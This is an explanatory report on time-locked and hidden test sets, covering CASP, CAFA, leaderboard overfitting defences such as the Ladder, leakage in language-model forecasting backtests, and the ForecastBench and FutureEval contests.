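CASP, the protein structure contest that began in 1994, uses the delay before a laboratory's result becomes public. A laboratory gives the organizers the amino acid sequence of a protein whose structure it is about to determine, or has determined but not published. The organizers post the sequence and invite predictions of the structure. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, automatic servers usually have 72 hours and human teams two weeks, and a team can submit up to five models. When the experimental structure arrives, independent assessors compare the predictions with it. The assessors may not compete in the category they judge.

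When a case arose matters less here than in medicine, because protein structures don't change as medical treatments do. The important date is when somebody first determined the structure, and this varies between targets. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes the targets as structures "about to be solved", but CASP also accepts proteins whose structures a laboratory has already determined. Researchers can even mark a structure as a CASP target when they deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive for such structures. Nobody knows the structures of some targets when predictions close. If a laboratory already knows the structure, CASP relies on the laboratory to keep it secret and on the short prediction window.

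CASP also differs from DREAM's model-to-data contests in that human teams can change their methods between one protein and the next, although each prediction is final. During the 2024 round, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, a new version of its structure prediction program, and many teams quickly began using it, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. A team's overall score in that round may therefore combine predictions from before and after it had AlphaFold 3.

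In CASP's 2024 round, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for more than 150 targets. The assessors found that predicting the overall fold of a single protein domain, a compact unit of a protein, was nearly a solved problem. CASP saw signs of a plateau after large gains in 2020 and 2022, and for 2026 it chose harder targets, such as antibodies bound to the molecules they recognize. A change in scores in 2026 could therefore reflect the choice of proteins as much as the quality of the methods. CASP asks its assessors to apply earlier criteria as well where they can, which helps with changes in scoring but not in difficulty.

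The 2026 prediction season had closed by September 11, and the organizers scheduled the release of the results for the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The news came from the supercomputer center itself. The report gives ranks without scores, so it does not show whether the plateau has ended.

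### Protein functions that databases record later

In CAFA (Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation), the organizers release a large number of protein sequences, and teams predict each protein's functions using a standard vocabulary called the Gene Ontology. Over the months after the deadline, database curators record new experimental evidence about some of the proteins. Those proteins become the test set, so even the organizers do not know at the deadline which proteins will count.

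The usual wait is four to six months, according to Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LAFA*. If a team correctly predicts a function that no laboratory has confirmed by then, the organizers count the prediction as wrong. A longer wait gives biologists more time to confirm such functions. The fourth round had the longest wait so far, five years, and covered 148 methods and 46,205 proteins, according to *On the state of protein function prediction*. The paper found clear progress since the second round, although several methods from the second and third rounds still made the top ten in many comparisons. Methods did worse on proteins that already had some confirmed functions before the deadline and gained others later.

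*Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge* (De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fifth round, whose entries closed in August 2023, brought further improvement over all earlier methods. *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation* (Friedberg, 2025) announced the latest round on October 16, 2025, with $50,000 in prizes on the contest platform Kaggle. The round closed on February 2, 2026, according to CLIST's *Standings CAFA 6 Protein Function Prediction*. A wait of the usual length would have ended between June and August, but no final analysis seems to have been published yet.

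CAFA's time lock keeps the test annotations out of the databases until entries close, but the findings behind them may already have been published. CAFA describes the test proteins as ones that received experimental verification during the wait. However, curators work largely from published papers and may not reach a paper until some time after it appears. If a curator recorded in March a finding that a journal published the previous autumn, and entries closed in between, a team could already have read the answer, or a model could have been trained on it.

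Phan and colleagues have built LAFA, a continuous version of CAFA. Developers submit their methods as containers that run without any connection to outside data, and LAFA is designed to score them again with each new release of the protein database, about every eight weeks. In the first trial, the researchers ran three published methods and four simple baselines on 7,401 proteins that had gained experimental evidence between the September 2025 and March 2026 releases. They produced the predictions after the evidence had come in, so the lock depended on the age of the methods' training data, not on the date of the predictions. The three published methods used training data from May 2025 or earlier.

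### How often did the answers not exist?

The table gives the three dates for each final test, counted from the day entries closed. For CASP and CAFA, "measured" means the date of the experiment that supplies the answer. For COVID-19, the table also includes the later set that did not count toward the ranking.

| Test data | Case arose | Case measured | Outcome known to someone |
|---|---|---|---|
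| COVID-19, contest leaderboard | before | before | before |
| COVID-19, January–March 2021 | after | after | after |
| Breast cancer, Oslo | before | probably before, at least in part | before, in nearly every case |
| CMI-PB, second round | before | probably before | probably before |
| CASP, 2026 | before | before or after | before or after |
| CAFA | before | before or after | before or after, but recorded after |

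The claim that the data did not exist at submission is strictly true of only one of these six test sets. It is also true of some CASP targets, and of CAFA if "data" means database entries. None of the three DREAM contests on patients, including the mortality challenge, ranked entrants only on outcomes that occurred after entries closed.

The organizers had practical reasons for this. The COVID-19 researchers collected data on later patients for eight weeks and got only 16 hospitalizations. A strict version of the breast cancer contest would have had to enroll newly diagnosed women and wait more than 12 years to match the Oslo follow-up. Using old tumors gave the organizers data on many deaths immediately, but the results reflected old treatments. None of the women in either dataset had received trastuzumab or similarly modern drugs, so even a perfectly secret test could not show how well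 the winning model would work for women receiving those drugs in 2012.

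## Which errors does a time lock prevent, and which does it miss?

Most of the contests described so far based their final scores on hidden test data that wasn't time-locked. How much this matters depends on the type of error. A hidden test set that the organizers use only once protects against adaptive overfitting just as well as a time-locked one. A time lock protects better against leakage, and it can expose drift. But it can't show how much of a fall in scores comes from drift and how much from overfitting. It also doesn't fix small samples or wrong labels.

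### How picking the best score inflates it

Suppose a team tests 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 50%, on the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The standard error of each score, the typical size of its error due to chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. If these chance errors are independent across models, the best of the 100 scores will on average be 2.5 standard errors too high, so the model the team picks will appear to be about 54% accurate.

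New data remove this bias. Each model's score is *a* + *e*, where *a* is its true accuracy and *e* is its luck on these 1,000 cases. Across all the models *e* averages zero, but the team picked the model with the largest *e*. If the team then tests that model on 1,000 cases that did not exist when they picked it, its score is *a* + *e*′. The choice could not depend on *e*′, so the expected value of *e*′ is zero, and the model will score 50% on average. Old cases would work just as well if nobody had used them to make the choice.

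The inflation grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks as the test set grows. With 1,000 models it is about 5 points, and with 100 models and 10,000 cases it is only 1.3. It also shrinks when the models make the same mistakes, because chance then raises or lowers their scores together. If the chance errors in any two models' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation falls from 4 points to 2. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are highly similar, and that this lets a test set be reused for longer.

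A time lock protects only the choices people make before the data arrive. If the organizers score 100 equally good final entries on 1,000 new cases, the winner will again look about 4 points better than it is, because they chose it for its high score. To get an unbiased estimate, they would need to test the winner again on other data.

Repeated feedback can inflate a score more than picking the best of many submissions does. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which an entrant submits lists of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority answer for each case. On average, the kept lists match the test answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 test cases, submitting 100 random lists should produce a final list that scores about 57% on the leaderboard, and submitting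 1,000 should produce one that scores about 71%. Accuracy on any other cases would still be 50%. The inflation grows with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test cases, whereas picking the best list inflates the score by only about √((log *k*)/*n*).

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated such an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, which are set aside for testing. Every case had 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout cases, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new cases.

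### Submission limits, the Ladder and the reusable holdout

Organizers who want a leaderboard can limit how much it reveals, most simply by limiting submissions. If a team's entries are equally good and independent, the best score of nine (the mortality challenge's limit) is on average 1.5 standard errors too high, and the best of 120 (roughly the random promoter challenge's limit) is 2.6 too high. The stricter limit therefore removes about two-fifths of the inflation. It helps more against the majority-vote attack, which gains faster from extra submissions. But DREAM organizers Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues point out in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) that such limits also keep teams from improving their models.

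Blum and Hardt's Ladder lets teams submit as often as they like but shows them a new score only when they have clearly improved. It works as follows:

1. Choose a step size *η*, such as 1 percentage point, and set the team's best error rate to infinity.
2. When the team submits an entry, calculate its error rate on the leaderboard cases.
3. If this is more than *η* below the team's best so far, round it to the nearest multiple of *η*, record it as the new best and show it to the team.
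4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

Suppose a team's best error rate is 20%. If its next entry has 19.4% errors, the displayed score stays at 20%, and the team can't tell whether the entry was slightly better or much worse. If the entry has 18.7% errors, the displayed score changes to 19%. With steps of 1 point, the score can improve only about 100 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the test answers. Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the displayed score is within about (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the best entry's true performance, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test examples. Because *k* appears only inside the logarithm, the bound grows slowly as submissions increase.

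They also give a version that sets its own step size by requiring an improvement larger than the typical chance variation in the difference between two entries' scores. In a simulated majority-vote attack on 4,000 leaderboard cases, an ordinary Kaggle leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings hardly changed, which suggests that honest teams would lose little.

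*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. The Ladder can also fail on small datasets. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated 120 cases with 1,000 features, none of them related to the outcome, and used about a third of the cases for the leaderboard. Their attacker submitted one model per feature, noted which one last improved the displayed score, kept that feature and repeated the process. After ten rounds, the model's squared error on the leaderboard was about 0.4, when a useless model should get about 1. The attack took nearly 10,000 submissions, so an ordinary submission limit would have stopped it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose showing teams an average over random resamplings of the leaderboard data, which makes small improvements harder to trace.

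The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues lets analysts see the training data but requires them to query the holdout data through a program. When an analyst asks for a model's accuracy, the program compares its accuracy on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added. After a fixed number of these holdout answers, it stops answering any queries. In their simulation with random labels, this prevented the overfitting that had produced the false 63%.

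### Kaggle contests showed little overfitting

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined how often entrants overfit to the leaderboard in practice, using 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle divides a contest's test cases into a public part, which supplies the leaderboard scores, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Entrants submit predictions for all the cases without knowing which part each belongs to. If they overfit to the leaderboard, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

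Scores on the public part of the test set were mostly not inflated relative to scores on the private part. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was usually within 2 points and about as likely to favor the private part as the public one. Five contests had larger gaps. One of them did not divide its test set randomly. Three had very small test sets, such as 90 public cases in one and 100 private cases in another. The fifth had about 4,000 cases, but they came from only seven people. Results were similar in the 86 contests that used other scores.

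The top tenth of submissions showed somewhat more evidence of overfitting, but in the four most popular accuracy contests the difference was at most about 1 point. One of those four received 35,247 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, where using 10,000 cases reduced the inflation from picking the best of 100 models to 1.3 points.

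They also question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable. Their evidence on this is weaker, because Kaggle limited how often entrants could submit. Small differences can also change who wins. In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with almost 2,000 participants, the team that led the public leaderboard fell to eighth in the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had said it adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

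Later studies have mostly found the same. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of contests, finds that public and private scores generally move together, though both can vary considerably. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models on five standard datasets. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of training settings and picked the best twice, once with separate validation data and once with the test data. Picking with the test data inflated the scores on all five datasets, but the effect was often small compared with other random variation. The ranking of the models barely changed as long as the settings were picked the same way for every model.

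Blum and Hardt's 2015 explanation is that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rules. Questions with many possible answers also leave less room for overfitting than yes-or-no questions, according to 2019 work that *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) summarizes.

The first explanation may not extend to benchmarks that report many scores, as those for language models often do. A model can set a record on one task or on some weighted average of tasks, so far more submissions produce new information. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested this with a version of the majority-vote attack on four language model benchmarks. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, it came first on the reused test data but not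 on fresh data in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the attacker saw the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all tasks. The attacks used 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi did not determine how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

### What a time lock adds

If a large hidden test set is already fairly safe from overfitting, a time lock is more useful when the test set is small or the data may drift. Medical contests often have far fewer than 10,000 cases. Kaggle's public and private cases usually come from the same period and source, so comparing them can't reveal drift. When researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labeled images, accuracy fell by 3–15% and 11–14% respectively. Fregonara and colleagues attribute these falls largely to differences between the old and new images. AI4Life's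 fall in the mortality challenge also seems to have been mostly due to drift.

A time lock also protects against leakage. A hidden test set is safe only if the organizers keep the answers secret and nobody else has published them. With a true time lock, the answers don't exist until after entries close, so they can't leak before then.

| How information could leak | Does a time lock stop it? |
|---|---|
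| A copy of a test patient's record, with the outcome, is in the training data | Yes |
| The answer is on the web or in a published paper | Yes, if the event itself happens after the freeze |
| An entrant copies the labels from the organizers' files | Yes |
| Staff fill in a field only after the outcome | Only if the organizers also freeze the inputs |
| A patient's lasting condition is already in the training data | No |
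| The organizers also compete | Only in part |

A late test date does not keep answers hidden if they were already known. In CAFA, for example, some protein functions may have been published before curators recorded them. Testing language models on past events has the same problem, because their training data may include reports of what happened.

A time lock can miss the error caused by a field that clerks fill in only when a patient returns. The organizers might freeze the programs in March, wait until June, and then run them on the patients' complete records. By then the clerks would have filled in the field for patients who had returned, so a program that relied on it would do very well. To prevent this, the organizers must save each record as it stood on the day of discharge, or run the programs on that day.

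Some features are closely tied to the outcome without being leaks. One is the "not for resuscitation" code that leading mortality models relied on. A doctor had already judged these patients to be gravely ill, so the models were partly repeating the doctor's prediction. The code existed before the patient died, so it was a legitimate input and a time lock would not have removed it.

Patients who appear in both the training and test sets are a problem when the outcome is lasting. If contestants must predict who has diabetes and the training data already show that a patient has it, including her in next year's test set adds little. The organizers have to remove such patients from one of the sets.

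A time lock stops organizers who enter their own challenge from looking up the answers, because the outcomes haven't happened yet. But the organizers still choose the patients, the scoring method and the length of the follow-up, and they may know the hospital's records better than anyone else. They could also choose the scoring method after seeing the outcomes, which would bring back the self-assessment trap. To prevent this, they need to publish the scoring rules before entries close and have someone else apply them, as CASP does with its independent assessors.

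### Separating drift from overfitting

A time-locked test gives each entry one score. A drop in that score, for example from an AUROC of 0.95 on the leaderboard to 0.85 on later patients, can have several causes.

The clearest way to tell drift from overfitting is to hold back a third group of patients, from the same period as the leaderboard patients, and score them only once, at the end. If the model scores 0.94 on this group, overfitting accounts for about 0.01 of the fall and the change of period for the other 0.09. This requires enough patients to spare. The 481 women held back in the breast cancer challenge were such a group.

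Organizers can also use a frozen baseline, a simple model that they fix before the leaderboard opens. Suppose its AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.82. Nobody tuned it to the leaderboard, so the fall of 0.04 must come from drift or chance. If drift harmed the entry equally, overfitting would account for the remaining 0.06 of the entry's fall. But drift may well have affected the two differently. A baseline that uses only age and sex would be unaffected by a change in diagnosis codes, while a model that uses a thousand codes might become much less accurate. It is fairer to compare each team's final submission with its first, which is usually similar but was built without feedback from the leaderboard. If both lose the same amount on later patients, overfitting is an unlikely cause.

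Retraining programs on more recent data, as in the mortality challenge's re-split, can help explain why their scores fell on new patients. If a program's score recovers, the age of the old training data probably caused the drop. If the score stays low, the program may have overfit, or the new test patients may be harder to predict.

A re-split trains a new model, so it tests the team's method rather than the model that failed, and the new run can introduce new errors. In Bergquist and colleagues' re-split, the AUROC of team tgaudelet's program fell from 0.807 to 0.158. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the model ranked the patients nearly backwards, and reversing its order would have given 0.842. A programming or data error seems a more likely cause than drift.

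### Small samples, wrong labels and predictions that change the outcome

Time-locked test sets tend to be small, because organizers have to wait for every case. With 100 yes-or-no cases, the standard error of a 50% score is 5 points, and the best of 100 equally good entries would score about 12.5 points above its true accuracy by chance. A small private test set has the same weakness. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a contest in ranking search results. The leader on 5,793 public queries ranked, on average, fourth by one measure and third by another on 45 private queries. With so few private queries, the drop could be due to overfitting or chance.

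A time lock also can't correct wrong labels, and their effect depends on the kind of mistake and on the score. The final mortality test recorded about 2,200 deaths among 168,708 patients. Suppose another 220 patients died in other states and were recorded as survivors. They would make up only 0.13% of the recorded survivors, so the AUROC of a perfect model would fall by less than 0.001. But a model that predicted every patient's true risk would seem to overstate the risk by about a tenth. The opposite mistake would lower the AUROC far more. If 220 of the 2,200 recorded deaths were really survivors, a perfect model would score only about 0.95. Testing on very recent outcomes may add to these errors, because registries have had less time to receive late reports and correct mistakes.

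The last problem is that a prediction made before the outcome can change it. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of returning to the hospital, and their doctors respond with extra care that halves the risk. About 20 patients return instead of 40, and the model appears to have overstated the risk twofold, even though its predictions were correct and useful. A test on past patients can't have this problem, since their outcomes are already fixed. Organizers of a time-locked test can avoid it by keeping the predictions from anyone who could act on them. In the mortality challenge, nobody linked the predictions to identified patients. This is harder with public forecasts, because a company that reads that its next model will fail a certain test may decide to work on that test.

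## How are AI forecasting systems tested on unanswered questions?

Two ongoing contests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, ask AI systems for the probabilities of future events and score the answers as the outcomes become known. They are the closest existing equivalent of a time-locked test set for forecasts about world events. The organizers accept the wait because the faster method, the backtest, is unreliable for language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. In a backtest, researchers try to limit a system to information available at a past date, then ask it about later events whose outcomes are already known. They get a score immediately, but they can rarely be sure that the system had no later information.

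### How backtests leak

A question's inclusion in a test can reveal its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a 2025 backtest could include the question only because she had already died. A system that has the date of the test can deduce that the answer is no without any information about her health.

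Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published data sets. One set contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in this set needed no forecasting for the same reason, as did at least 10% of those in a second set, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions that could have resolved to any of their possible answers by the test date, but this leaves them with fewer questions.

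Some researchers instead write the questions after the events, from news reports. These reports tend to cover things that happened, often in details nobody would have asked about beforehand. One question in such a data set was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of that data set's yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

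Web searches are another source of leakage. Researchers can tell a search engine to return only pages from before a certain date, but website owners often update a page without changing its date. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 14, 2024, that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Filtering out updated pages doesn't remove all leakage, because today's search engine still chooses and ranks the rest, which can hint at later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics near the top, although the date had no strong link with politics until January 2021.

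Leakage can also come from the model's training data. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this parametric leakage in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date after which a model should have no knowledge of events, but they offer it as guidance for users and don't guarantee it. The model's release date is a safer boundary. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, November 15. They concede that this could have been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a visit.

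Telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not work well either. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes. In a May 2026 review, Metaculus noted that most claims of AI matching the best human forecasters were based on backtests, and that nobody had reliably reproduced them in large live tests.

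### How much leakage inflates a score

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model did better on the earlier ones, researchers suspect it memorized answers. But a model also has more legitimate information about the months around its cutoff than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested the check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared its Brier scores with the crowd's. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061, so the check would have wrongly flagged all four.

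Zhang and Stadie also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate leakage from this legitimate advantage, however many questions the researchers add. They then calculate how much a partial leak could be worth. Let *h* be the forecast a model would make honestly, *y* the outcome (1 or 0), and *w* the share of the distance to the outcome that leaked information moves the forecast. The model then states

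(1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*,

and its Brier score is (1 − *w*)²(*h* − *y*)². Suppose the honest forecast is 0.4 and the event happens, which gives a score of 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.7, the score falls to 0.09. Half the leaked information has removed three-quarters of the error, and a *w* of only 0.3 would remove 51% of it. The gain is largest on surprising outcomes. An honest forecast of 0.9 for an event that happens has an error of only 0.01, so leaked information can hardly improve it. The share of contaminated questions is therefore a poor guide to how much leakage has inflated a score.

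To measure the inflation, researchers need a comparison from outside the backtest. They can look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorized outcomes stop there. Or they can compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events in question. Zhang and Stadie checked both methods on pairs of twin models, deliberately training one model in each pair on leaked outcomes. The methods detected the leak, tracked its size and found nothing in the clean twin. In commercial models, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five other models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. Some backtests may therefore be sound, but researchers need extra evidence to show it.

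Even when a model has clearly memorized outcomes, the effect on its forecasts can be hard to detect. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above or below 2%, for 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024. They compared these with models trained only on text from before fixed dates. Some of the comparison models reached an AUROC of 0.64 even though they could not have learned most of the answers, apparently because they associated certain years with good or bad times. Random guessing, which scores 0.5, is therefore too low a baseline. Six of seven modern models still did significantly better than a set of comparison models that had no access to the outcomes.

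Arunkumar and colleagues then had the models read US central bank documents and used their readings to estimate current growth. Using models that could have memorized the outcomes changed the size of the errors by only a few percent, but with 50 quarters of data, the test could reliably detect only changes of about 9% or more. The results therefore couldn't show whether memorization had helped.

### ForecastBench

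The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives entrants 500 questions about the future in each round. Half are "market questions", taken from four forecasting platforms, such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or state probabilities. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates and public data such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The organizers can therefore produce new dataset questions indefinitely at little cost.

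The organizers fix the questions ten days before forecasts are due. For each market question, they include the platform's current probability, or price. Entrants submit one forecast per market question and up to eight per dataset question. A system enters a preliminary ranking once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after submission. It enters the main leaderboard after 50 days.

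The human benchmark comes from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports that 39 of them made forecasts once, in July 2024. The latest AI models have forecast none of the same questions, so the organizers adjust the Brier scores for question difficulty. For a market question, they subtract the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so a negative adjusted score is better than the market's. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on the 57 of their market questions that had resolved, and the market averaged 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173.

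The organizers convert the superforecasters' adjusted score to an index on which 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores about 50. They first add the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions, about 0.0769 in August 2026, to get 0.0596. The index is then 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6. Because the market's average changes, indexes from different months are not directly comparable. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the market's average error rose, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. The leading AI system's index of 76.6 in August was better than the superforecasters' that month, but would have looked worse next to their April index.

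Earlier in 2026, the superforecasters led the best AI models by 0.017 Brier points overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By July that lead had probably disappeared. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. To test whether the humans were still better, the institute resampled the questions at random, as DREAM does with patients. The *p*-value, the chance of a human lead at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

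A high *p*-value does not prove that Cassi and the superforecasters perform equally well, especially with only 57 resolved market questions on the human side. Dominus puts Cassi's adjusted market score at −0.0220. The 95% intervals around this score and the superforecasters' score extend about 0.017 either way, more than three times the gap between the two scores, so either side could really be ahead. The institute says the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned to collect new ones in fall 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts in teams, but here they worked largely alone and updated little. This objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

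### FutureEval

Metaculus compares AI systems with people more directly, because its human forecasters answer some of the same questions over the same days. Its FutureEval contest runs in four-month seasons, each with $50,000 in prizes. In the spring 2026 season, 173 forecasting bots competed on 327 questions, 30 of which Metaculus later annulled. Staff write questions on many subjects, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by March 15. Some questions call for a yes-or-no probability, others for a choice among several options or a range of numbers.

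A new question opened to the bots every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom Metaculus picks for their records on the platform, also answered 99 of the scored questions. They had three days for each, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Developers could change their bots during the season, as CASP teams can change their methods between proteins, but each forecast was final when its question closed.

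For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten bots into one and those of the Pros into another. If the event happens, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the Pros' probability. If the event doesn't happen, the same formula is applied to the probabilities that it won't. For example, if the bots' forecast is 60% and the Pros' is 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(60/70), or −15.4, if the event happens and 100 × ln(40/30), or +28.8, if it doesn't. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

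Metaculus picks the ten bots by their results on the questions the Pros did not answer, so luck in the selection cannot inflate their score against the Pros. It also gives some of the bots' questions less weight when their outcomes are likely to be correlated. Dropping these weights in the spring season left the same ten bots at the top and only swapped the eighth and tenth places. The 99 questions shared with the Pros all had equal weight.

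The table gives the bot team's average score per question in each season with a Pro team. Metaculus calculated the intervals for the first five seasons. The last interval is a rough estimate from the *p*-value in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
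| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the bots clearly closed most of their gap with the Pros, but the contest can't show which group is ahead now. If questions vary as much as they did in the spring and their outcomes are independent, distinguishing a gap of 1.25 points from chance would take roughly 800 shared questions. Individual bots have also moved up in a joint ranking of people and bots, where Pros took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer.

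A time lock doesn't protect against flaws in the scoring. Some FutureEval questions have whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month. Some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making the forecasts more accurate. People drawing a curve on the website could not easily do the same. Metaculus changed the format of these questions when it discovered the problem.

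### Why these tests work, and what still weakens them

Both contests depend on having hundreds of questions that resolve quickly. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026. By August 2026, ForecastBench had more than 3,000 resolved market questions from 33 rounds, as well as dataset questions. The subjects also vary enough that a single surprise rarely decides many questions. Tesla's deliveries have little to do with the global temperature in March, so a forecaster's bad luck on one question is unlikely to carry over to the other.

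Questions that resolve quickly and unambiguously are not a fair sample of what people want to know. Many are about prices, sports results or weather, where a system that can process a lot of data has an advantage. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that several superforecasters raised this objection. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders considered the outcome nearly certain. Good scores on such questions are weak evidence about how well a system would forecast, say, a political crisis with few precedents.

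Picking the best of many entries inflates scores here too. One superforecaster warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market before the correction. Dominus argues that it is fair to judge these two without the correction because others had already singled them out.

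A time lock also leaves systems free to copy other people's forecasts. ForecastBench supplies the market price, and Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus calculates that the institute's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 on the index with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better. Most of these systems' apparent skill on market questions could therefore have come from the crowd. Cassi's system scored 76.6, so it added something to the price it was shown, though entrants may also look up newer prices before they submit.

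FutureEval hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, which keeps its main comparison fair, but bots can still look for betting odds on the web. In a *Financial Times* test that Good Judgment describes, an AI system predicted US interest rate decisions about as well as the market did, but its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Relying on prices may be sensible, but it would not help on a question nobody had forecast before.

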